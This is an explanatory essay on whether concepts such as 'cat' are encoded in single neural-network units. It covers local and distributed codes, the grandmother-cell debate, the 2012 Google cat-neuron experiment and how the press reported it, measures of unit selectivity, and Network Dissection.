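# Whether concepts such as "cat" are located in single units of a neural network

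## What a unit is, and what it would mean for a concept to be located in one

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small computing elements, called units or, by analogy with the brain, neurons, joined by connections of differing strength. Training adjusts these strengths until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. No one specifies what the units in the middle of the network should represent, so when a trained network can tell cats from other things, how it does so is an open question. One unit might stand for "cat", or the concept might exist only as a pattern over many units, none of which means "cat" by itself. Psychologists and neuroscientists have debated the same question about the brain since the 1960s. It drew wide notice in machine learning in 2012, when a Google network trained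 on unlabelled video frames turned out to contain a unit that responded to cat faces.

A unit computes one number, its activation. It multiplies each number that comes in by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that the weights model the effect of synapses, the links between nerve cells. The function f, called the nonlinearity, can be a threshold that gives 1 if the sum is high enough and 0 otherwise. Many modern networks use a rule that keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Under that rule, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give an activation of 1. Swapping the two inputs lowers the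 sum to −0.5, so the activation is zero.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The activations of a whole layer on a given input form a list of numbers called the activation vector. For a layer of 1,000 units, this is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, with one axis per unit. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the units' activations, and a single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. Every unit in the next layer also takes a weighted sum, so it can detect a concept that lies along a direction that combines several units as easily as one that lies along an axis. However, the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which gives some reason to look for concepts in single units first, though they may not be there.

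Many of the experiments use convolutional networks, long the standard design for images. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations called a channel, which shows how strongly one visual pattern is present at each position. Researchers usually count a whole channel as one unit and take its highest or average value when they need a single number.

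The transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a vector for each word or word fragment in the text and revises it layer by layer. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes how the MLP projects the vector into a space with more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, projects the result back down and adds it to the original vector. A language model's "neurons" are normally the coordinates in this larger space after the nonlinear function has been applied.

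### Local and distributed codes

A layer that has to distinguish four things can use one unit for each, or it can use two units, A and B, and represent each thing by one of their four on-off combinations.

| Concept | Four units, one each | Two units (A, B) | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| dog | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| car | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| bus | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

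The four-unit scheme is a local code, in which one unit stands for one concept. In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. These definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), and later writers on both sides of the argument have started from them.

Unit A in the two-unit code is on for cat and dog, so an observer might label it "animal". Unit B is on for cat and car, which have little in common. Neither unit stands for "cat", but a unit in the next layer can still detect cat. It gives A and B a weight of 1 each and fires when the sum passes 1.5, which happens only for cat. Other weights can detect the other concepts. For example, A minus B passes 0.5 only for dog.

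Two units now represent what previously took four, and the saving grows quickly. Twenty on-off units can represent 20 concepts in a local code and 1,048,576 distinct patterns in a distributed one. But the distributed code can fail when several things are present together. A local code can show a dog and a car by switching on both units, but in the two-unit code dog and car together produce (1, 1), which is the pattern for cat. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that codes built from broadly tuned, overlapping units work only when few of the things to represent occur at once. A single weighted sum also cannot make some groupings. No choice of weights on A and B will put cat and bus above a threshold and leave dog and car below it, so a network that needs that grouping has to add a unit for some combination of A and B.

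Sparse distributed codes lie between the two extremes. Each concept activates only a few units, and each unit serves several concepts. If every concept uses 3 units out of 100, there are 161,700 possible patterns, and each unit belongs to 3 per cent of them. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), warn against confusing sparsity, the fraction of units that a thing activates, with what they call perplexity, how unrelated the things are that activate a given unit. A sparse code can have high perplexity. In the rat's hippocampus, for example, the same cell can mark quite different places in two very similar surroundings.

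Plaut and McClelland also point out that a code is local or distributed only relative to some set of entities. Their example is a 1981 model of reading with units for letters and units for words. The letter units are a local code for letters but a distributed code for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is active for many words. Similarly, unit A in the table is a local code for "animal" and one part of a distributed code for "cat". Whether a network "uses single units" therefore depends on which concepts are meant. An image classifier usually has one output unit per label in its last layer, so it is local for those labels by design. The dispute is about the layers between the input and the output, where training determines what the units do.

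### From grandmother cells to distributed representation

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made the first detailed proposal that single cells stand for whole objects. In 1967 he predicted "gnostic" neurons for things such as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places, grouped into areas of cortex that he called gnostic fields. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the idea to work on the visual system that had found cells responding to more specific stimuli at each stage of processing. Konorski supposed that this progression continued at later stages. He also knew of patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after damage to one part of the brain, and damage to a gnostic field would explain this loss.

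The name that stuck, "grandmother cell", came from a joke that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, without knowing of Konorski's proposal. In the joke, a neurosurgeon in the Urals finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", from any angle, in photographs and in caricature. The surgeon removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but has lost the concept of his own, so he remembers the red dress that walked around the house but not who wore it. The surgeon then goes on to study grandmother cells.

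The grandmother cell hypothesis is less silly than its reputation suggests, although textbooks soon mentioned it mainly to reject it. Gross's definition allows many cells to respond the same way, so the loss of one or two would go unnoticed. Horace Barlow, who also studied vision, proposed an intermediate position in 1972, in which a small number of cells represents each percept. He called them "cardinal" cells because cardinals rank below the pope and are more numerous.

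By the mid-1980s, distributed codes had a worked-out theory to support them. Hinton and colleagues argued for them partly on the basis of how networks learn. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, then changing the weights to record that chimpanzees like onions also raises the network's estimate of the probability that gorillas do. If each animal has its own separate unit, this doesn't happen unless the designer adds another mechanism. A distributed code can also represent a new concept with a new stable pattern over the existing units, so it doesn't need a spare unit with the right connections.

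They had to meet an obvious worry, which is that shared units would mix everything up, and as it happens they met it with the word "cat". Their network has a bottom layer that detects letters and a top layer whose units stand for elements of meaning. Each unit in the middle fires for a whole set of words, and it sends input to every element of meaning that belongs to any word in its set. One such unit is hopelessly ambiguous. But a meaning unit switches on only if all the active middle units support it, and in their example the only elements of meaning that every set containing "cat" supports are those of cat. The chance that a wrong element slips through is

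(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where p is the share of words that have the element in their meaning, w is the number of words in each set and u is the number of active middle units. With ten words per set, ten active units and p at 1 per cent, this comes to about 2 in 100 billion. With p at 20 per cent it is about 24 per cent. The scheme depends, in other words, on elements of meaning that are each fairly rare.

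Hinton and colleagues also trained a network of this type, with 20 middle units, on 20 words. It gave the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. When they removed one middle unit, errors rose slightly across several words, to 140 in 10,000 trials, but no word was lost completely. In 83 of those errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. In a network with one unit per word, removing a unit would erase one word and leave the rest intact.

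The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who contributed to the same two-volume work in 1986, held in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) that a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and that a single unit stands for something finer-grained than a concept. On this view, anyone looking for a single "cat" unit is looking at too fine a scale.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has been the most persistent defender of local codes. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he argued that the neuroscience fits them far better than most of his colleagues believed. His later post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, gives the most defensible version of the claim, which is that single neurons code for familiar categories, such as a well-known person, a word or a type of object. On this view, a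 neuron responds most strongly to its own category and more weakly to similar ones, and recognition happens when its firing passes a threshold. A neuron can therefore respond to things it does not code for, so a few weak responses to other things do not refute the hypothesis. Nor does the failure to find a cell for a face that the animal has never learned. In the 1981 reading model, for example, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", but each word still has one unit. Plaut and McClelland, who reject Bowers's conclusion, agree that the model no longer treats "time" as a word if the unit for "time" is removed.

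Their main objection is that nobody can say what "one thing" a unit stands for. People recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before, so a unit for toast must cover a class, but classes can be divided endlessly, in this case by bread, browning or topping. Wherever the localist stops dividing, a single unit will cover things that differ in ways that matter in some context. Bowers answers that a tulip on McClelland's table needs its own unit only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips, and that otherwise a general tulip unit is enough. This answers the complaint that there are too few neurons to give each thing its own unit. It deals less well with finer distinctions, which Bowers suggests other active cells at lower levels may carry. If so, much of what a person sees in a tulip is represented outside the tulip unit.

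### Four things "located in" can mean

In Lettvin's story, the surgeon's cells fired only for mothers, and they fired for a mother in any form. Removing them removed the concept, and no other cells could take their place. People who say that a network has a cat unit may be attributing any of these properties to it, and each property needs a separate test.

The weakest sense of "located" is selectivity, meaning that the unit responds much more strongly to cats than to everything else. Researchers test this by running many inputs through the network and comparing the unit's activations. The result holds only for the inputs tried, because a unit that responds most strongly to cats among a thousand kinds of object might respond even more strongly to a kind that wasn't tested.

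Abstraction is the stronger claim that the unit responds to the idea of a cat and not just to visual features such as pointed ears or striped fur. To distinguish the two, a test needs unusual examples of cats (a line drawing, a hairless breed, or the written word if the network takes in text) and other objects that share those features, such as striped cushions. Recordings from human patients have made this kind of abstraction the best-known claim about biological neurons.

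Neither of these shows what the unit does. The unit has a causal role only if the network's later output depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention, such as setting the unit to zero or increasing its activation, to see whether the network's treatment of cats changes. *Grandmother cells* (2016), which questions the causal importance of such neurons in the brain, found no reported case of a patient who had lost the recognition of a single, highly familiar object. That is suggestive, but brain damage seldom removes exactly one group of cells, and would hardly ever do so if the copies were scattered. In an artificial network, the experimenter can remove any unit.

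The strongest claim is exclusivity, that no other unit carries the concept. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* treats one neuron per concept as an extreme reading of the grandmother cell. In Lettvin's story about such cells, the surgeon had to remove thousands of them to erase one concept. Testing exclusivity in a network would require checking whether any other unit, or combination of other units, can also distinguish cats from everything else.

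Even in a very small network, some of these claims can be true of a unit while others are false. Suppose the two-unit code from the table has a third unit, C, in the next layer, which fires when A + B passes 1.5. C is on for cat and off for dog, car and bus, so its selectivity is perfect on these four inputs. If the output layer takes its input directly from A and B, and every weight leading out of C is zero, then removing C does not change the output, so C has no causal role. C is not exclusive either, because A and B together already carry all the information that C does. The four inputs are not enough to test for abstraction, because if every cat in the training pictures had striped fur, C might be a detector of stripes.

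Unit A is the reverse case. It responds as strongly to dogs as to cats, so it would fail any test of selectivity for "cat". But setting it to zero changes the pattern for cat to (0, 1), so the network classifies every cat as a car.

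## The cat neuron of 2012: what was built, measured and found

The cat unit came out of research on human faces, and the researchers tested for cats only after they had found a face unit. At the time, programs that detected faces or cats in photographs usually learned from large collections of hand-labelled pictures. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), at Google and Stanford University, asked whether a network could develop a detector for one kind of object without any labels. They named the grandmother cell as their inspiration. They reasoned that if a face unit formed without labels, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just from seeing many of them.

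### The network and its training

The training set consisted of 10 million colour images, each 200 by 200 pixels. Each was a single frame from a different YouTube video, to avoid near-copies. To estimate how common faces were, the team ran a standard face detector on 100,000 small patches cut from the frames, and it found a face in fewer than 3 per cent of them. A second version of the paper, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Le, Monga and colleagues, 2013), reports that about 17 per cent of whole frames contained a face. Neither version gives a figure for cats, but the team noticed that body parts and pets were the most common objects in the frames, which gave them the idea of testing for cats.

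The network was an autoencoder, meaning it was trained to reconstruct its input from its internal activations. It had three stages, each with the same three steps.

In the first step, filtering, each unit computed a weighted sum over an 18-by-18 window of its input. Unlike a convolutional network, the network had separate weights for each position, so a "neuron" here is a single unit covering one region of the picture, not a whole channel. Even the units at the top covered only a limited area, and the team resized the test pictures to fit it.

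In the second step, L2 pooling, each unit squared the filter responses in a 5 by 5 neighbourhood, added them up and took the square root. If two filters respond with 3 and 4 and the rest with zero, the pooling unit's activation is 5. It stays 5 if the two responses swap places or one of them changes sign. A small shift in the image that moves activity from one filter to its neighbour therefore has little effect on the pooling unit's activation.

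The third step, contrast normalisation, subtracted from each value a weighted average of the values around it, then divided the result by a measure of the strength of activity in that neighbourhood. This made faint and strong patterns similar in strength. The output became the input to the next stage.

The network had nine layers, arranged in three stages of three steps each. It had about 1 billion adjustable weights, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. Le and colleagues remarked that the human visual cortex has about a million times as many neurons and synapses as their network.

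Training changed only the weights of the filtering steps, so as to make the following sum as small as possible for each stage:

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

The first term is the reconstruction error. Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stage's input for training image i, and W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of filter responses to it. A second set of weights, W₂, turns these responses back into an estimate of the input. The term is the sum of the squared differences between this estimate and the original input. It is small only if the filter responses preserve most of the information in the input.

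The second term penalizes activity. Hⱼ holds the fixed weights that determine which filters feed pooling unit j, so the square root is that unit's activation, apart from the small constant ε, which keeps the formula well behaved near zero. The term sums these activations, and λ, which the team set to 0.1, sets their weight relative to the reconstruction error.

The penalty is lower when filters that tend to respond together share a pooling unit. Suppose there are two pooling units with two filters each. If both filters of the first unit respond with 1 and the other two with 0, the pooled values are 1.41 and 0, and the penalty is 1.41. If instead one filter of each unit responds with 1, both pooled values are 1 and the penalty is 2, although total filter activity is the same. With filters that respond together grouped this way, each pooling unit covers a family of related patterns, and any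 one image activates few pooling units.

Nothing in the formula refers to objects, so whatever cat unit emerged did so because it helped to describe video frames compactly. But the formula isn't neutral about the kind of code the network ends up with. It makes it expensive to have many pooling units active at once, which favours sparse codes over broadly distributed ones. The experiment can't say whether a network trained without that pressure would form similar units. (In later work on language models, researchers use sparse autoencoders as instruments for examining other networks. Here the autoencoder was itself the network under study.)

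Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Each copy of the network ran on 169 machines. The team trained five copies in parallel on different parts of the data, and central servers combined their updates.

### How the team found the cat unit

A trained autoencoder has no output labelled "cat", so Le and colleagues had to search for a unit that behaved like a cat detector. They ran 10,000 pictures of cat faces from an existing research collection through the network, along with 18,409 other pictures drawn at random from ImageNet, a large library of labelled photographs. For each neuron, they set 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations and counted how many pictures it would classify correctly if all activations above the threshold were taken to mean "cat". Each neuron kept the score from its best threshold, and the paper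 reports the best neuron. The researchers therefore needed labelled pictures to identify the unit, but used the labels only after training.

The procedure was the same for faces and human bodies, with 13,026 positive examples and 23,974 others in each case. The paper's summary of results, in per cent correct, follows.

| Detector | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
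| Best neuron, random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best neuron, trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Best neuron | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for cats, 74.8 per cent for the best neuron and 67.2 per cent for the best linear filter, but the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

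The "best linear filter" is a weak baseline that involved no training. The team cut 100,000 patches at random from the training images, measured how closely each test picture matched each patch, and kept the patch that separated the two groups best. Other methods that learn without labels did little better on cats. Two standard autoencoders scored 67.5 and 68.3 per cent, and a method that sorts small images into clusters scored 68.5 per cent.

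The random-weights row is more informative because it indicates how much luck in the search could have raised the score. The team used the same pictures to choose the neuron, set its threshold and score it, and the best of a very large number of candidates will always look somewhat better than it really is. But when the team ran the same search on the network before any training, the best neuron reached only 66.0 per cent, 1.2 points better than always answering "no". Luck in the search can hardly account for much more than that, and the trained network's advantage over always answering "no" is about 10 points.

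This comparison leaves a second problem because the cat pictures and the other pictures came from different collections. All the cat pictures were of faces, while a random photograph from ImageNet can show anything at any distance. A unit could gain accuracy from any consistent difference between the collections, including how photographers framed their subjects. Testing the neuron on a second set of cat pictures, taken from another source and not used to choose it, would have helped with both problems.

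### How good a detector it was

The best cat neuron classified 74.8 per cent of the 28,409 pictures correctly, but always answering "no" would score 64.8 per cent, because 18,409 of the pictures were not of cats. The neuron got about 2,840 more pictures right than this baseline, whereas a perfect detector would have got 10,000 more, so it achieved about 28 per cent of the possible gain. By the same measure, the face neuron achieved 48 per cent, the body neuron 34 per cent, and the best linear filter for cats between 7 and 9 per cent.

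The accuracy also doesn't show how many cats the neuron detected. The gain over always answering "no" equals the number of cats that pass the threshold minus the number of other pictures that pass it. A gain of 2,840 could come from 2,840 cats and no other pictures, from 6,000 cats and 3,160 other pictures, or from all 10,000 cats and 7,160 other pictures. The neuron misclassifies about 7,160 pictures in each case, but these would be very different units, and researchers have since used measures of selectivity that distinguish them.

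The team produced the picture that made the neuron famous, a blurred but unmistakable cat's face, by searching numerically for the input, of a fixed overall strength, that would most activate the neuron in the trained network. They also collected the test pictures that activated it most. Both methods show only what produces a unit's strongest responses. Most of the errors occur among the thousands of pictures that activate it less.

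The pictures that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look more accurate than it is. In the 2013 text, Le and colleagues describe a variant of the network without contrast normalisation. Its best face neuron scored 82.5 per cent at its best threshold, which means it got roughly 6,500 of the 37,000 test pictures wrong. Yet when they display the 48 test pictures that activated this neuron most, they identify only one false positive, a decorated computer mouse.

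In the most telling control, which also concerned faces, the team ran the face detector over the training frames, removed every frame in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7 to 72.5 per cent, which is good evidence that much of the face neuron's performance depended on the faces in the videos and did not simply arise from the architecture. But 72.5 per cent is still well above the untrained network's 67.0. The detector surely missed some faces, which may explain part of the remaining difference. The rest presumably comes from features that faces share with other things, such as rounded outlines, which a network can learn without seeing a face. The paper reports no such control for cats, so nobody knows how much of the cat neuron's 74.8 per cent accuracy depends on having seen cats.

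Two other studies from the same circle suggest that the basic result was not a fluke. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) built a very similar network with 1.8 billion weights, using graphics processors instead of the large cluster, and trained it on their own set of 10 million YouTube thumbnails. Their best cat neuron scored 73.0 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for the best one in an untrained network. Their best face neuron scored 88.2 per cent, higher than in the original. The network, images and software were new, but the check was not fully independent, because Ng co-wrote both papers and Le helped with the reproduction.

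They then trained a network with 11.2 billion weights and found, to their surprise, that its best neurons were less selective. The cat score fell to 69.4 per cent, the face score to 86.5 and the score for upper bodies from 80.2 to 74.5. One run at each size is weak evidence, and they reported that more careful tuning improved the numbers slightly. Still, the result counts against the expectation that larger networks produce cleaner concept units. The larger network may have represented cats just as well but spread the information over more units, which a test that scores one neuron at a time cannot detect.

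### What the experiment left open

Le and colleagues showed that a unit somewhat selective for cat faces can form in a network trained without labels. This was the claim they set out to establish, and it was new for images as uncontrolled as these. Much of what people later inferred from the cat neuron concerns properties that the paper never tested.

The test of selectivity was whether the neuron could separate cat faces from a random mixture of photographs. Some of these must have shown other animals, but the paper doesn't break down the results by what the pictures contained. A neuron that responded to any furry face with two forward-facing eyes could have achieved the same score. Testing it on pictures of dogs, foxes and rabbits would have settled this. The team's own pictures of human faces would have partly settled it, but the paper doesn't report how the cat neuron responded to them.

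It is also, strictly speaking, a cat-face neuron. Every positive example showed a cat's face, so the results don't show how the neuron responds to a cat seen from behind, a cat curled up asleep or a drawing of a cat. The team ran some tests of this kind on the face neuron. They enlarged, shrank and shifted ten pictures of faces, and used ten sequences in which a head turns by up to 90 degrees. The neuron's average response held up well, especially against changes of size and viewing angle. The paper's conclusion attributes such tolerance to "these neurons" in general, although the paper describes the tests only for faces. Even for faces, tolerance to turning and resizing does not amount to responding to the idea of a face.

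No one tested whether the network used the cat neuron by removing it or raising its activation. Such a test would have shown little in the original network, because the neuron was in the highest layer. Nothing in the network took input from it except the weights that rebuild the stage's input during training. Like unit C in the earlier example, the neuron could be a good indicator of cats and still have no influence on how the network processed images of them.

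The paper also reports only the best neuron for each concept, so we don't know how many others came close. Neighbouring units in this network look at overlapping parts of the picture, so it would be odd if only one of them carried information about cats. A related experiment on faces suggests the same. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng replaced the large autoencoder with a clustering method that needs much less computation. They cut 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels from YouTube thumbnails and learned 150,000 high-level features from them. A handful of these features were good face detectors, each for faces at a particular position and size.

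The system then grouped similar features together, and one of the resulting units responded to faces over a wide range of positions and sizes. It scored 80 per cent on the labelled test, by a measure that combines the share of faces a unit finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The best of the narrower features scored 86 per cent. The unit that looked most like a general face neuron was therefore one of several that represented faces, and not the most accurate. Nobody had looked for one special face unit in advance, and reporting only the top scorer would have given the impression that there was one.

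### The ImageNet result

The paper's other main result is an accuracy of 15.8 per cent at sorting ImageNet photographs into about 20,000 categories. Readers have often conflated this result with the cat neuron, but it came from a different procedure. The team trained the network on unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet images, then attached classifiers, one per category, to the highest layer. They trained these classifiers on labelled ImageNet photographs, then used labels to adjust the entire network, which took a week on 2,000 machines.

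Each classifier could draw on the whole top layer, so the result is evidence about the information in many units together. The paper doesn't examine whether the classifiers for cats used the cat neuron, or whether that neuron was still selective for cats after further training changed its weights. This was the only version of the network in which removing the neuron could have visibly affected how it labeled cats.

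The result, 15.8 per cent, was a large advance on the previous best of 9.3 per cent. The same network reached 13.6 per cent when it was trained only on labelled photographs, from random starting weights. The network's size and design therefore account for 4.3 of the 6.5 points gained, and learning without labels accounts for the other 2.2.

### How the press told it

The paper's abstract, which describes the network as "sensitive to" cat faces, is worded more cautiously than its section on cats, which claims that the network learns the "concepts" of cat faces and human bodies. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, a post on Google's blog, Dean and Ng (2012) wrote that one artificial neuron had "learned to respond strongly to pictures of... cats", which is accurate enough. They also wrote that the network had discovered what a cat looked like, putting "discovered"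 in quotation marks.

*How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), published in the New York Times, brought the story to a much larger public. It says that the network "taught itself to recognize cats" and "looked for cats" when presented with 10 million images. In fact, the researchers did the searching, using labelled pictures after training had ended. The 16,000 computers in the headline were processor cores in 1,000 machines. The article also says that the network roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier systems on 20,000 kinds of object, whereas the paper claims a 70 per cent improvement. The article does not mention how often the cat neuron was wrong. Ng urged caution about biological comparisons and called the likeness between the network's weights and synapses "a loose and frankly awful analogy".

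Other outlets simplified further. Owano (2012) wrote in *Google team* that "computers can teach themselves to recognize cats". History of Information's *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers Appears to Emulate Activity* presents the 15.8 per cent figure with the cat and face results and explains it as "3,200 items in all". This wrongly suggests that the system had mastered about a sixth of the categories, when the figure is the share of photographs it labelled correctly.

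The most quoted line came from Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders at Google, who told Markoff that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat". Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* reprinted that remark but left out what Dean said next in Markoff's article, "We probably have other ones that are side views of cats." Dean was guessing, but if he was right, the network had no single unit for "cat".

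## Selectivity: how narrowly a unit responds

Researchers have used several measures of selectivity, which often give conflicting results for the same unit. The result depends on whether they look at the unit's average response, the whole range of its responses or only the strongest ones. It also depends on how common cats are in the test pictures. About 35 per cent of the pictures in the 2012 test showed cats. The share is far smaller in most collections of photographs, and for that reason alone, a unit that seemed to be a good cat detector can be wrong most of the times it responds.

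### One concept, several scores

The class selectivity index compares averages. If μ_cat is the unit's average activation on pictures of cats and μ_other its average on all other pictures, the index is

(μ_cat − μ_other) / (μ_cat + μ_other)

For a unit whose activation never falls below zero, the index is 1 if only cats activate it and 0 if cats and other things activate it equally on average.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) equals the probability that a randomly chosen cat picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen picture of something else, counting a tie as half. A unit that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and one that always responds more to cat pictures than to other pictures scores 1.

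Precision is the share of pictures picked out by the unit that show cats, and recall is the share of all cat pictures that the unit picks out. Both depend on what counts as picking out. Researchers often measure precision only on the pictures that activate the unit most, such as the top 60.

Suppose 200 of 100,000 photographs show cats. An invented "fur unit" has an activation of 5 for 180 of the cat photographs, 6 for 1,996 photographs of foxes, rabbits and fur coats, and 0 for all the others. An invented "Siamese unit" has an activation of 10 for 60 photographs of Siamese cats and 0 for all the others.

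| Measure | Fur unit | Siamese unit |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Precision, 60 strongest responses | 0% | 100% |
| Precision, all responses above zero | 8% | 100% |
| Recall, all responses above zero | 90% | 30% |

The fur unit's average activation is 4.5 for cats and 0.12 for other pictures, which gives the high index. Its AUROC is also high, because it does not respond to nearly all of the other pictures. Yet none of its 60 strongest responses is to a cat, and only 8 per cent of the pictures it responds to show one. The Siamese unit responds only to cats, but it does not respond to 70 per cent of them.

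The fur unit's precision over all responses is only 8 per cent, largely because cats are rare. The unit responds to only 2 per cent of the other pictures, but there are 499 of those for every cat. If half of the photographs showed cats, and the unit still responded to 90 per cent of the cats and 2 per cent of the rest, its precision would rise to 98 per cent. The index and the AUROC would stay the same, since neither depends on the relative numbers of cats and other pictures.

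### Object units in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for object units in a convolutional network trained to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The network had the same design as AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. It learned from 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, without any labels for objects. Recognising objects can still help a network classify scenes. When the team stripped photographs down to the few objects that the network needed to classify the scene correctly, the bed remained in 87 per cent of the bedrooms.

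To find out what a unit responded to, researchers ran 200,000 images through the network and kept those that activated the unit most. To find which part of each image mattered, they covered a small square of it at about 5,000 different positions and recorded how the activation changed. Paid workers looked at these parts of the top 60 images, named a theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The unit's precision was the share of images that fit. The researchers then analysed the units with a precision above 75 per cent, which made up around 60 per cent of each layer.

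In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects by this method. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each lamp unit responding most to a particular type of lamp. A network of the same design trained to name objects had 15 units for dogs and others for parts of dogs. This counts against exclusivity, because concepts important to a network's task often had several units. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to the scene (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

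The method's weakness is that it uses only 60 of the 200,000 images, or 0.03 per cent. The Siamese unit would easily pass the 75 per cent standard as a cat detector, and the workers' task would not reveal the cats it missed. Zhou and colleagues also compared the units with a separate set of scenes in which people had outlined every object, and reported that many units marked out their objects well. Three years later, members of the same group made this comparison the main test.

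### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers' judgements with a large set of images in which people had already labelled 1,197 visual concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts include objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

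For each unit, the method collects the activations at every position in every image and finds the level that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and highlights the positions above that level. It then compares the highlighted area with the labelled area for each concept, over all the images, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area both highlighted and labelled "cat" / area highlighted, labelled "cat" or both

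If a unit highlights 100 pixels, the cats cover 150 and the two areas overlap on 60, the IoU is 60/190, or 0.32. Misses and false alarms both lower the score. The team called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, and gave each unit only its best-matching label.

The threshold of 0.04 has to be low to some extent, because a unit can highlight only about 0.5 per cent of the total area. If a concept covers 5 per cent of that area, the unit's IoU is just 0.1 even when everything it highlights falls within the concept. But the threshold also admits poor matches. A unit passes if 8 per cent of what it highlights is cat and it highlights 8 per cent of the cat area. The team reported that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

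In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, human raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, other raters accepted 91 per cent of the labels that people had written and 71 per cent of the automatic ones. In the first layer the figures were 82 and 37 per cent, partly because the label library had few names for simple patterns. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, sorts the 194 units by kind: 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. The 2014 paper's figure for objects was 141, so the count evidently depends on the labelling procedure.

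The task a network was trained on affected which kinds of detectors it had. Networks trained without human labels, to predict something about the images themselves, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, from 256 to 768 units, produced detectors for more concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new ones.

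### Rotating the axes

The experiment most relevant to single units tested whether they are easier to interpret than weighted combinations of units. An earlier study had found that random combinations were just as easy to interpret. If so, countless combinations would look as meaningful as a "cat unit", and a researcher would have found the unit only because units are the natural place to look.

To test this, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the axes at random, so that each new axis was a weighted combination of all the old ones. In a layer with one cat unit and one dog unit, for example, a 45-degree rotation turns the pattern for cat from (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71) and the pattern for dog from (0, 1) into (0.71, 0.71). The first new axis then has the same value for both animals. The layer keeps all its information, because the next layer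 could rotate the axes back. If f(x) is the layer's original output, r = Qf(x) is the rotated version, and g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)).

The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell as the angle of rotation increased, and was 80 per cent lower after a full rotation. This is good evidence that training had aligned concepts with individual units in this layer more than chance would. But the network doesn't need such units to classify well, since the rotated version would classify identically. The remaining 20 per cent show that even an arbitrary set of directions yields some "detectors" by this standard, so a match for a single unit is weaker evidence than it looks.

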